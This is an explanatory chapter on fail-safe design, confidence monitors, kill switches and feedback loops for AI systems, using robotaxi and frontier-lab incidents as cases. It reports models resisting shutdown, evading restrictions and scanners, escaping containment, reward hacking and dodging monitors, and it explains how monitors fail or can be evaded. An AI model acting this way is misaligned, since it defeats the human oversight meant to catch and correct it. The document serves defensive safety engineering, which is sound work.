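When a building loses power, the electric lock on a fire door should unlock so that people can get out, but the lock on a bank vault should stay locked. Locksmiths call the fire-door lock fail-safe and the vault lock fail-secure.

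In engineering, a fail-safe puts a machine into a safe state, one in which it does no harm, when power or control is lost. The fire door and Hendrycks's lift brakes work this way. A fail-safe default in computer security is closer to the vault, because it refuses anything that no rule permits.

On the page that Levchenko reproduces, Saltzer and Schroeder credit the security principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that a designer's mistakes are easier to notice when the system lists what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. If a legitimate action is missing from the list of permitted actions, the system refuses it and somebody soon complains. A gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed, because the system allows something it shouldn't while normal work carries on.

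The permission lists described under least privilege are fail-safe defaults, but they don't replace fail-safes in the engineering sense, and the two can conflict. If an AI agent manages a building's doors and nobody thought to permit the command that unlocks every stairwell, the permission system will block that command during a fire, as designed, and people won't be able to get out.

### Designing a fail-safe

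The engineer's version takes four steps:

1. Name the safe state.
2. Choose the trigger that sends the system there.
3. Arrange things so that reaching the safe state needs no action from the part that failed.
4. Test it.

The safe state for a lift is a stationary cabin. If the cables lose tension, the brakes apply automatically, and an inspector can test this by releasing the tension and watching the brakes close. Defining a safe state, triggering it and testing the trigger are all harder for a system built around an AI model.

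#### Naming the safe state

When a model that only answers questions fails or is unsure, stopping is often the right choice. But stopping can also leave an agent's job half finished, or a person without an answer they need.

| Task | What a sudden stop leaves behind | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Moving customer records to a new database | Some records in each database, and neither complete | The old database stays in use until the new one is complete and checked |
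| Updating a company's servers | Two versions that may not work together | Every server returns to the old version |
| Answering someone who describes chest pain | An error message | A fixed message, written by people, that gives the emergency number |
| Watching a network for intruders | No one watching | A simpler detector takes over and alerts the staff |

The last row comes from *Idea*, a forum post on AI regulation. In its scenario, a company relies on a model to spot cyberattacks, then hears credible reports that copies of the model are colluding to launch one. The company needs to switch the model off at once, but would then lose its defence. The post proposes planning a fallback in advance, either a weaker but more reliable AI system or a system without AI.

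An agent's safe state therefore changes as the work proceeds. For each step in the plan, a designer can note what an interruption would leave behind. If that result is unacceptable, the agent can work on a copy and replace the original only at the end.

#### Choosing the trigger

The lift's trigger is reliable because a broken cable can't hold tension. A language model's mistakes are harder to detect because its text is usually equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. Ordinary code can detect some failures, such as when the program crashes, the agent exceeds its budget, or it repeats one action fifty times. These are good triggers and take little effort to check. A plausible mistake sets off none of them, so designers turn to the model's own confidence or to another model's assessment.

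#### Doing without the failed part

A permission that expires automatically can cut off an agent's access even when the agent's judgement has failed. An instruction such as "stop if you think something has gone wrong" depends on that judgement. Ordinary code can give an agent access for one minute at a time and renew it only while a separate supervising program reports that all is well. If the agent hangs, the supervisor crashes or the connection between them drops, the access expires. The train driver's handle in the first section works the same way.

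This arrangement needs the safe state from the first step, because access can lapse at any moment and the agent must always be able to lose it safely.

#### Testing it

A team can kill the agent at each step of a task, disconnect the monitor, and replace the model's output with a deliberately wrong answer to see whether any safeguard responds. Such tests find many faults but can't prove that none remain. Course notes on software safety from Central Connecticut State University point out that some safety requirements concern what a system must not do, and no number of tests can demonstrate that it never will. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise argue that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of how the system works inside, as well as testing. Nobody yet understands a large model as thoroughly as engineers understand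 a lift brake, which is a good reason to build the fail-safe from parts that people do understand.

### Testing the confidence monitor

Hendrycks doesn't say at what level of confidence, or of likely harm, his proposed monitors should halt the system, but a short calculation does.

Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, H the cost of that harm, and S the cost of stopping, including whatever the delay does to people who needed the action. Acting costs p × H on average, while stopping costs S. The system should stop when

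p × H > S, or equivalently when p > S / H

Suppose the travel assistant from earlier is about to make a booking. A wrong one would lose the user £600, and stopping to ask would take £30 worth of their time. The threshold is 30/600, or 5%, so the assistant should book only if it is more than 95% sure. If a mistake would cost £60,000, it should book only if it is more than 99.95% sure.

The rule is sound, but it needs the true value of p, and the monitor has only the confidence the model reports. Suppose the model reports 99% confidence for each of 1,000 bookings. The system lets them all through, and the designer expects 10 mistakes and a loss of £6,000. If the model is actually right 90% of the time, there are 100 mistakes and a loss of £60,000. Stopping to ask every time would have cost £30,000.

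#### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its main training, but noticeably less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant.

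Phan and colleagues reported a worse result in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence level. GPT-4o answered about 3% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence was too high by about 90 percentage points on their measure. This overstates the problem in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that leading models had failed. But fail-safes are meant for unusual cases, and on these questions GPT-4o's stated confidence gave almost no warning that its answers were wrong.

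Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offered an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets the best score. They proposed telling the model a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence c then expects to gain

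c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

by answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. This is the stopping rule again, with the examiner setting the costs.

OpenAI released figures with the paper that show how much guessing adds to a model's errors. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, and it almost never declined to answer. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was right 22% of the time and wrong 26% of the time, and it declined to answer about half the questions. An organisation that chose between them by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, which made nearly three times as many errors.

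Designers sometimes use agreement among several models as a substitute for confidence, but Kohli's panel of judges was sometimes unanimous and wrong.

#### What correction can and can't do

A designer can measure the gap between a system's reported confidence and its actual accuracy, then correct for it. If a test on a few thousand cases with known answers shows that the system is right only 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, ordinary code can replace 99% with 90% before applying the stopping rule.

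That makes the confidence right on average, but it doesn't help the monitor tell good decisions from bad. Suppose that, of 1,000 bookings made at "99%", 900 are routine and nearly all correct, while the other 100 involve an unfamiliar booking site and are nearly all wrong. After the correction, all 1,000 have a confidence of 90%, and the monitor must stop either every booking or none. It needs another way to separate the groups, such as a rule that sends bookings on unfamiliar sites to the user. Varshney's advice on rare combinations of features, mentioned in the first section, follows the same reasoning. The correction also goes out of date when the model or the kind of work changes.

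A model may also be confident about the wrong thing. An agent can correctly be 99% sure that a command will delete a folder, even though nobody wanted the folder deleted. CCSU lists the right command at the wrong time as one way a reliable system can be unsafe. An attacker's text can also raise the confidence a model states, since the model reads that text first. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to continue, though low confidence is still a reasonable cause to stop.

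### A thousand false alarms a day

Hendrycks's other monitor estimates the likelihood of harm, and it would probably be a model too. Suppose it watches agents that take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and that it catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Both figures would be respectable in a published test.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

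Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. For even half the alarms to be real, the monitor could stop at most about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

The monitor may still be worth its cost. If each alarm uses £5 of staff time, the company pays about £5,000 a day to prevent nine harms, so the monitor pays for itself when an average harm costs more than about £560. But the people who work with the system deal with alarms every few minutes and almost never see the benefit. A manager can count the delayed jobs but not the harms that were prevented. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row has reasonably learned to expect that the next one is false. The testers in Anthropic's experiment similarly grew less careful over a session. Somebody then raises the threshold until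 the alarms stop, or switches the monitor off to meet a deadline, supposedly for a short time.

Changing the monitor to raise fewer false alarms helps, but it usually then misses more harmful actions, as happened when a second stage of reasoning was added to Claude Code's auto mode. It is often easier to give the monitor fewer actions to check. If ordinary code can identify the 2,000 actions a day that nobody could undo, and all the harmful ones are among them, the same monitor raises about 20 false alarms and nine true ones a day, few enough for a person to review properly. The response to an alarm can also be milder than a halt. Delaying an email for ten minutes does little harm, so under the stopping rule a fairly weak suspicion justifies it.

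### Cruise: a safe state that caused injury

Driverless cars provide the best-documented cases of fail-safes around learned systems. Their software is trained for one job, unlike a general-purpose model, but it has had to select safe states on public streets, and officials have investigated when it selected the wrong one.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and ran over her. Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using reports from investigators hired by Cruise. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

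A Cruise driverless car was carrying out a safety procedure when it dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet and seriously injured her. According to the recall notice filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, Cruise's software responded to a collision by either pulling over out of traffic or staying still, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise said that its car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. An error in its map contributed, because the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

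The industry calls the condition the car was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the standard behind the term defines it only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the risk need not be minimal. Stopping at the kerb is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but it wasn't in this case, and the software could have detected the exception only by correctly perceiving the collision it had just misperceived. The fail-safe therefore relied on the part that had failed, contrary to the third step of the procedure.

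The investigators reported no hardware or software fault, so a monitor that checks for faulty components would have found none. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

A much simpler check than the collision software ended the manoeuvre. A wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's legs, and the car slowed to a stop when it detected that it wasn't moving as it should. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel-slip check could stop the car without detecting that a person was there.

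Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote help and not move until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone under the car. He suspects Cruise preferred pulling over partly because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic. His account relies on partly redacted reports, and he advises readers to assume they show Cruise as favourably as possible. Cruise's own statement matches his account on the facts relevant here, and the company recalled the software in November 2023.

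### Waymo: every copy falls back at once

Systems that wait for human help when unsure can face delays if many ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog.

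According to Waymo's filing with California's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests began to far exceed their usual number. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

An example with invented numbers shows why the change was so abrupt. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, no car waits long. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, even though each car is behaving as designed. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes.

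Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This figure counts stops rather than cars, and one car could make several, although the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car.

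The stops mattered because some of the cars blocked emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold, so the outage had overloaded the backup channel too. Reports of trouble to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., even though Waymo had already suspended the service. The agency cautions that its records weren't designed to measure the effect of robotaxis, which can be hard to separate from that of the power cut.

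Stopping to ask for help is a sensible safe state for one car at one broken traffic light. Waymo says it adopted this protocol as a precaution during its early deployment, and that the protocol had worked in smaller outages but no longer suited the size of the fleet. The cars all relied on the same remote workers, and a single cause led hundreds of cars running the same driving software to ask for help in the same hour. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to solve when each car and each remote worker deals with one vehicle at a time.

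Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and a way to tell the whole fleet that a district has lost power. Both changes give the cars or the staff information about the fleet that no single car could have worked out.

A company that runs thousands of copies of a language model faces the same risk if every copy passes its doubtful cases to the same team. A new type of document, or a fault at a supplier that every copy uses, could make them all unsure at once. A test of this fallback has to trigger it in many copies at once and measure how long the last one waits. Capping the number of copies that can wait for a person also helps, provided the system stops accepting new work at the cap.

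The two cases also show why no single safe state works in every situation. Cruise's car pulled over when it should have stayed still. On the night of the blackout, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park because staying still had caused the trouble.

### The kill switch

Hendrycks's last suggested fail-safe is a switch that shuts off all instances of an AI system. Its value depends on decisions that somebody has to make before an emergency.

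The off switch has to work outside the model. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models had interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, so asking the model to stop is not enough. Ordinary code should cancel the agent's credentials, close its network connections and then end its processes. The order matters because the agent may have started other programs or scheduled jobs that keep running without it, and cancelling the credentials removes their access too. The switch cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

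Someone also has to be willing to use the switch. If the only person with the authority is a sales director in another time zone, the switch is of little practical use. The designer should apply separation of duties only to restarting the system, so that a restart takes two people but any one of several people on duty can stop it. A mistaken stop would interrupt service for some hours, but requiring two people to stop the system would prolong every real emergency. This arrangement also gives a disgruntled employee, or an intruder with that employee's password, an easy way to cause an outage. That risk grows with the number of people who depend on the system, which is another reason to have the fallback ready.

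Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a stop function in high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one has not taken effect yet. It is better engineering than a bare kill switch because it requires a safe state as well as a halt. The article doesn't define a safe state, so the provider has to, and an assessor should ask for a written definition for each kind of task. The assessor can also ask when somebody last pressed the button on the live system and how long everything took to stop.

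Even a stop switch that always works helps only if someone knows there is a reason to press it. In Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests, nobody knew that the machines were online, so nobody had a reason to stop the runs.

### When the safeguard itself is unavailable

When the servers running a model-based safeguard go down, the guarded model either stops or carries on without it, and the designer has to decide which. The system can fail closed, blocking every action until the safeguard returns, or fail open, letting the actions through. The driving cases involved the same choice, with a human in the safeguard's place. Waymo's cars waited for the remote worker, while Cruise's car moved before one could connect.

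Software engineers already make this decision when they configure Kubernetes, a widely used program for running applications across many servers. Kubernetes can send each proposed change to an outside checker, and the administrator sets whether the change is rejected ("Fail", the current default) or accepted ("Ignore") if the checker doesn't reply. Anyone judging an AI system can look for the equivalent setting. They should worry if nobody knows what it is, because a program that ignores an error from its safeguard fails open, even if nobody decided that it should.

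Against random breakdowns, failing open looks harmless. Suppose a safeguard has a miss rate of 10% and is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If harmful actions are equally likely at any hour, the overall miss rate is

0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 10.1%

which nobody would notice. Failing closed, by contrast, would stop all work for those nine hours.

If the system fails open, an attacker who can tell when the safeguard is down, or can overload it, will act only then, and the safeguard will miss all of those actions. Failing closed removes that opportunity, but it lets an attacker halt the whole service by overloading the safeguard. An ordinary outage will also create strong pressure to bypass the check, and the bypass may stay in place after the outage ends.

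For most agents, the best approach is to choose which actions to allow and which to hold by type. While the safeguard is down, ordinary code can let the agent read files and prepare drafts, since those actions are harmless or easy to undo, and hold payments, deletions and outgoing messages in a queue. That keeps much of the service running, which makes people less inclined to bypass the check. When the safeguard comes back, the queued actions should return to it gradually so that the backlog doesn't make it fail again. Someone should also check whether each action still makes sense, because a queued payment may be a duplicate if the user gave up waiting and paid by hand.

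## Making the system pull back as it goes wrong: negative feedback

Negative feedback measures how far a system has moved from where it should be and pushes it back. It acts earlier than a fail-safe, which acts once something has broken or the model is unsure, but it only helps if the correction comes soon enough.

### How delay spoils a correction

A household thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop. It measures a quantity, the temperature of the room, and compares it with a limit, say 20 degrees. If the room is colder, the thermostat corrects this by switching on the heating. The strength of the correction depends on the size of the boiler, and there is a delay while the radiators warm up.

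The feedback is negative because the correction opposes the change. Positive feedback amplifies a change. Hendrycks gives the example of melting ice, which makes the Earth reflect less sunlight and absorb more heat, so more ice melts.

To see what delay does, suppose a system that can both heat and cool adjusts a room once an hour. Let xₜ be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm at hour t, and let k be the strength of the correction. With an up-to-date reading,

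xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k × xₜ

but if the reading is an hour old,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k × xₜ₋₁

The table starts with a room that has been 4 degrees too warm for some time.

| Reading and strength | Start | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | 5 h | 6 h | 7 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date, k = 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An hour old, k = 1 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| An hour old, k = 1.5 | 4 | −2 | −8 | −5 | 7 | 14.5 | 4 | −17.75 |
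| An hour old, k = 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

In the second row, the system reaches the right temperature after an hour but keeps cooling because its reading still shows a warm room, and the temperature then swings back and forth indefinitely. A stronger correction makes the swings grow, while a weaker one settles the room but takes most of a working day. A designer working with a slow sensor therefore has to accept a gentle response.

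Delay can also make a correction useless. Cooling a room late still cools it, but stopping an agent after it has sent a confidential file doesn't bring the file back. Delay does even more harm when the problem grows by itself. If a program starts copies of itself and their number doubles every ten minutes, one copy becomes eight in half an hour and 64 in an hour.

### What a watchdog would measure

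Hendrycks's watchdogs could disconnect or reset an AI that grows too powerful or behaves hazardously, or set other AIs to disempower it. He doesn't specify a unit of measurement or a limit for the watchdogs, so the designer has to choose both.

No instrument measures an agent's power directly, but ordinary code can count some of its ingredients, such as the copies running, the money spent, the permissions held and the machines contacted. It can't count the agent's influence over the staff who read its reports. Recognising hazardous behaviour usually takes judgement, so the detector will probably be a model, with the misses and false alarms described in the previous sections.

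The three responses also differ in who carries them out and how long they take.

| Response | Who acts | Likely delay | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | Ordinary code, once a monitor or a person decides | Seconds | Anything the AI has already sent or changed |
| Reset to an earlier version | Staff who have kept that version and know it works | About a day, in the ChatGPT case below | The effects of everything the faulty version did |
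| Opposition by other AIs | Another model | Hard to predict | A second powerful system that needs limits of its own |

Opposition is the least convincing of the three. The opposing model may share the first one's flaws, and giving it enough access to disempower a rival increases the quantity the loop was meant to limit. If each model reacts to the other's last move, the pair could also overshoot, like the heating system acting on an old reading.

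Something close to Hendrycks's watchdog now exists. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which is a sensible default when doubt remains.

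If the two periods run one after the other, an hour can pass before anything stops. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own account leaves it to the teams, who may hesitate to interrupt an expensive training run. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored.

### How much happens before anyone reacts

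The damage an agent can do during the delay depends on its speed and on how many copies are running:

actions before the stop = copies × delay / time per action

Suppose an agent acts once every 10 seconds and a person reviews its work after 30 minutes. The agent takes 180 actions before the review. At that pace, 700 agents, about as many as joined the Hugging Face attack, would take 126,000. The ten-second pace is invented, but it isn't extreme for software.

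| Number of agents | Fastest permitted pace | Delay | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One action every 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 180 |
| 700 | One action every 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 126,000 |
| 700 | One action a minute | 30 minutes | 21,000 |
| 20 | One action a minute | 30 minutes | 600 |
| 700 | One action every 10 seconds | 35 seconds | 2,450 |

The third and fourth rows improve the result without faster detection. A cap on spending, pace or the number of copies takes effect even if no monitor has noticed anything wrong. Ordinary code counts to the limit and refuses the next request, much as a fuse melts when the current is too high, whatever the cause.

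A cap has to apply to the combined total for all agents. If each agent may spend £50 but can also start new agents, the group has no limit. A shared service that the agents can't alter should therefore track the total. Caps also slow down legitimate work, and a company that needs 700 agents for a job will raise the limit to 700. They work best against harms that accumulate over many actions, such as purchases or messages. A single command can delete a database without exceeding any cap, so it needs an approval step instead.

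The figure in the last row comes from Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November 2026. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that every research task has an identifier, and the software running the model asks a central service for permission before producing output. If a monitor or a person has stopped the task, the service refuses, so the model's cooperation is never needed. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests. That rule already covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

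The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate this delay. But the 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to intervene, and CNews rightly asks in *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) how long the monitor takes to notice a problem. If that takes half an hour, removing the 35 seconds would reduce the total delay by about 2%.

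### When the loop rewards the fault: GPT-4o in April 2025

A loop that measures the wrong quantity can strengthen the fault it should correct. Hendrycks describes a system that ranks advertisements by learning from clicks. Ads at the top get more clicks because of their position. If the system underestimates that effect, it mistakes those extra clicks for a sign of quality and keeps a poor ad at the top. If it overestimates the effect, it underrates whichever ad is at the top and keeps reordering the list.

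Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to its model GPT-4o made it sycophantic. It flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the signal could reward agreement even when agreeing didn't help them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement,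 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but this was weak evidence because the trial measured much the same kind of approval that training had just rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

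The correction took about five days from the start of the release:

1. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the release, and it finished on Friday.
2. By Sunday, early usage and users' reactions had made it clear that the model was misbehaving.
3. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm.
4. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

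The new instructions quickly corrected part of the problem, and the slower rollback corrected the rest. Both were possible because OpenAI still had the previous version and a way to switch to it. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and restoring the old model couldn't undo whatever they had done on the new one's advice. The release reached everybody in about a day, but the problem took three days to become clear, so a slower release would have exposed fewer people.

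OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let poor behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. These changes give the feedback loop a limit it had lacked, though that limit still depends partly on testers' judgement, which in this case was better than the measurements.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their own work after models misbehaved. These pauses were feedback loops in which people did the measuring and the correcting.

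| Pause | Trigger | Delay before it | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Unwanted actions during limited internal use | OpenAI gives no figure | New tests, further training and a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions |
| OpenAI's training, announced in August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that the coming model Astra might be dangerous in cyberattacks | At least a week from the attack | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
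| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Unauthorised access to real systems during tests | About three months from the earliest breach | A new classifier, with manual review for some environments |
| OpenAI's training, September | A model's unauthorised internet access, and agents' conduct on US government sites | About five days from the unauthorised access | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |

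#### Judging a sequence of actions

The first pause concerned a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, while this one kept trying. In one case, staff had told it to post a result only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and published the result on a public website. In another, after a scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions so that the scanner no longer recognised them.

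Each action in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user reviews it. It also turned the failures into tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over longer jobs. When OpenAI replayed a small number of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

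The replay is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI published no miss rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model ran a command to end every process it was permitted to end on a machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

The published result also shows that a late correction can't undo the use others have already made of an output. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other people had already seen it and built on it. One later entry that built on it came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

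#### Slow detection in July and a faster response in September

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, too late for its response to shorten the attack. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Afterwards, OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let jobs resume one by one as each met new controls. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

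Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that such pauses should last long enough for a company to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is also good feedback design. A thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is warm, however long that takes. But Axios adds that market pressure may determine how much time the companies allow themselves.

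The September pause had a vaguer condition for resuming training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is confident. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed its agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September and says that a kill switch failed.

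In July, OpenAI took a week to trace the attack, whereas The Insider reports that an automated monitor caught the September incident. Detection may have improved in between, but two cases don't establish a trend, and catching one incident doesn't show how many others the monitor missed.

#### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its higher-risk training environments (sets of tasks, with tools and scoring, that the model practises on) for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed shut until a person could review them or an updated classifier was ready. Anthropic also briefly stopped its internal cyberattack tests. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the pauses, says that stopping the training environments probably cost much more than stopping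 the tests, and that neither company paused everything.

A partial pause is a weaker correction, but a company can begin it sooner and keep it up longer. Its value depends on whether the company stops the right part. Anthropic had reason to choose training environments. In April, before it knew about the breaches, it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those it was using.

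#### After the restart

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the training environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and blocked the models from accessing the internet.

A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. This flaw was more serious than a slow response, because a feedback loop can't correct what its sensor doesn't detect. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

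By late November, neither company had announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, says Anthropic had delayed one stage of training to strengthen its safeguards and temporarily suspended some tests with internet access. OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra but released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. Five days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Such a limit would work like a cap, since it would apply without another incident to trigger it.

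In all these loops, the company that loses money during a pause also decides when to end it. Applying separation of duties would mean giving an outside evaluator a say in whether the company has met its condition for restarting, and the evaluator would need to be able to test that condition.

### Correcting the system or training the model

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can block the action or stop the job, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Alternatively, the developer can use the alarm as a penalty in training, so that the model becomes less likely to set it off again.

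The second use sounds better, because it should remove the fault itself. But a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the detector doesn't notice. Suppose cheating on a task earns g extra points, the detector catches it with probability d, and being caught costs c points. Cheating still pays on average when

g > c × d

If cheating gains the model 10 points and getting caught loses it 100, cheating lowers its average score once the detector catches more than 10% of cases. But if the model happens on a form of cheating that the detector catches only 5% of the time, it gains 5 points on average, and training reinforces that form even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. The number of alarms falls whether the model stops cheating or switches to cheating that the detector usually misses, so the developer may think the fault has gone while the detector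 has become less useful.

Anthropic saw a mild version of this in February 2026. It had rewarded a model for honesty, and the model raised its score by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version that hadn't yet learned the habit, and changed the environments that had encouraged it. When Anthropic later added a classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. For the same reason, Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning.

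Blocking alone also leaves the model with whatever tendency caused the alarm. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring and tried to get round safety monitors. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. Faults learned in training can therefore spread well beyond the original tasks, although Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause of such behaviour.

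When training has rewarded a fault, the safest correction is usually to fix the task or scoring that rewarded it. If a developer does train the model against a detector, a second detector can be kept out of training as a check. If alarms fall on the first detector but not on the second, the model has probably learned only to satisfy the first. The two detectors need to work differently, because otherwise the same evasion may fool both.

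### Learning from failures: antifragility

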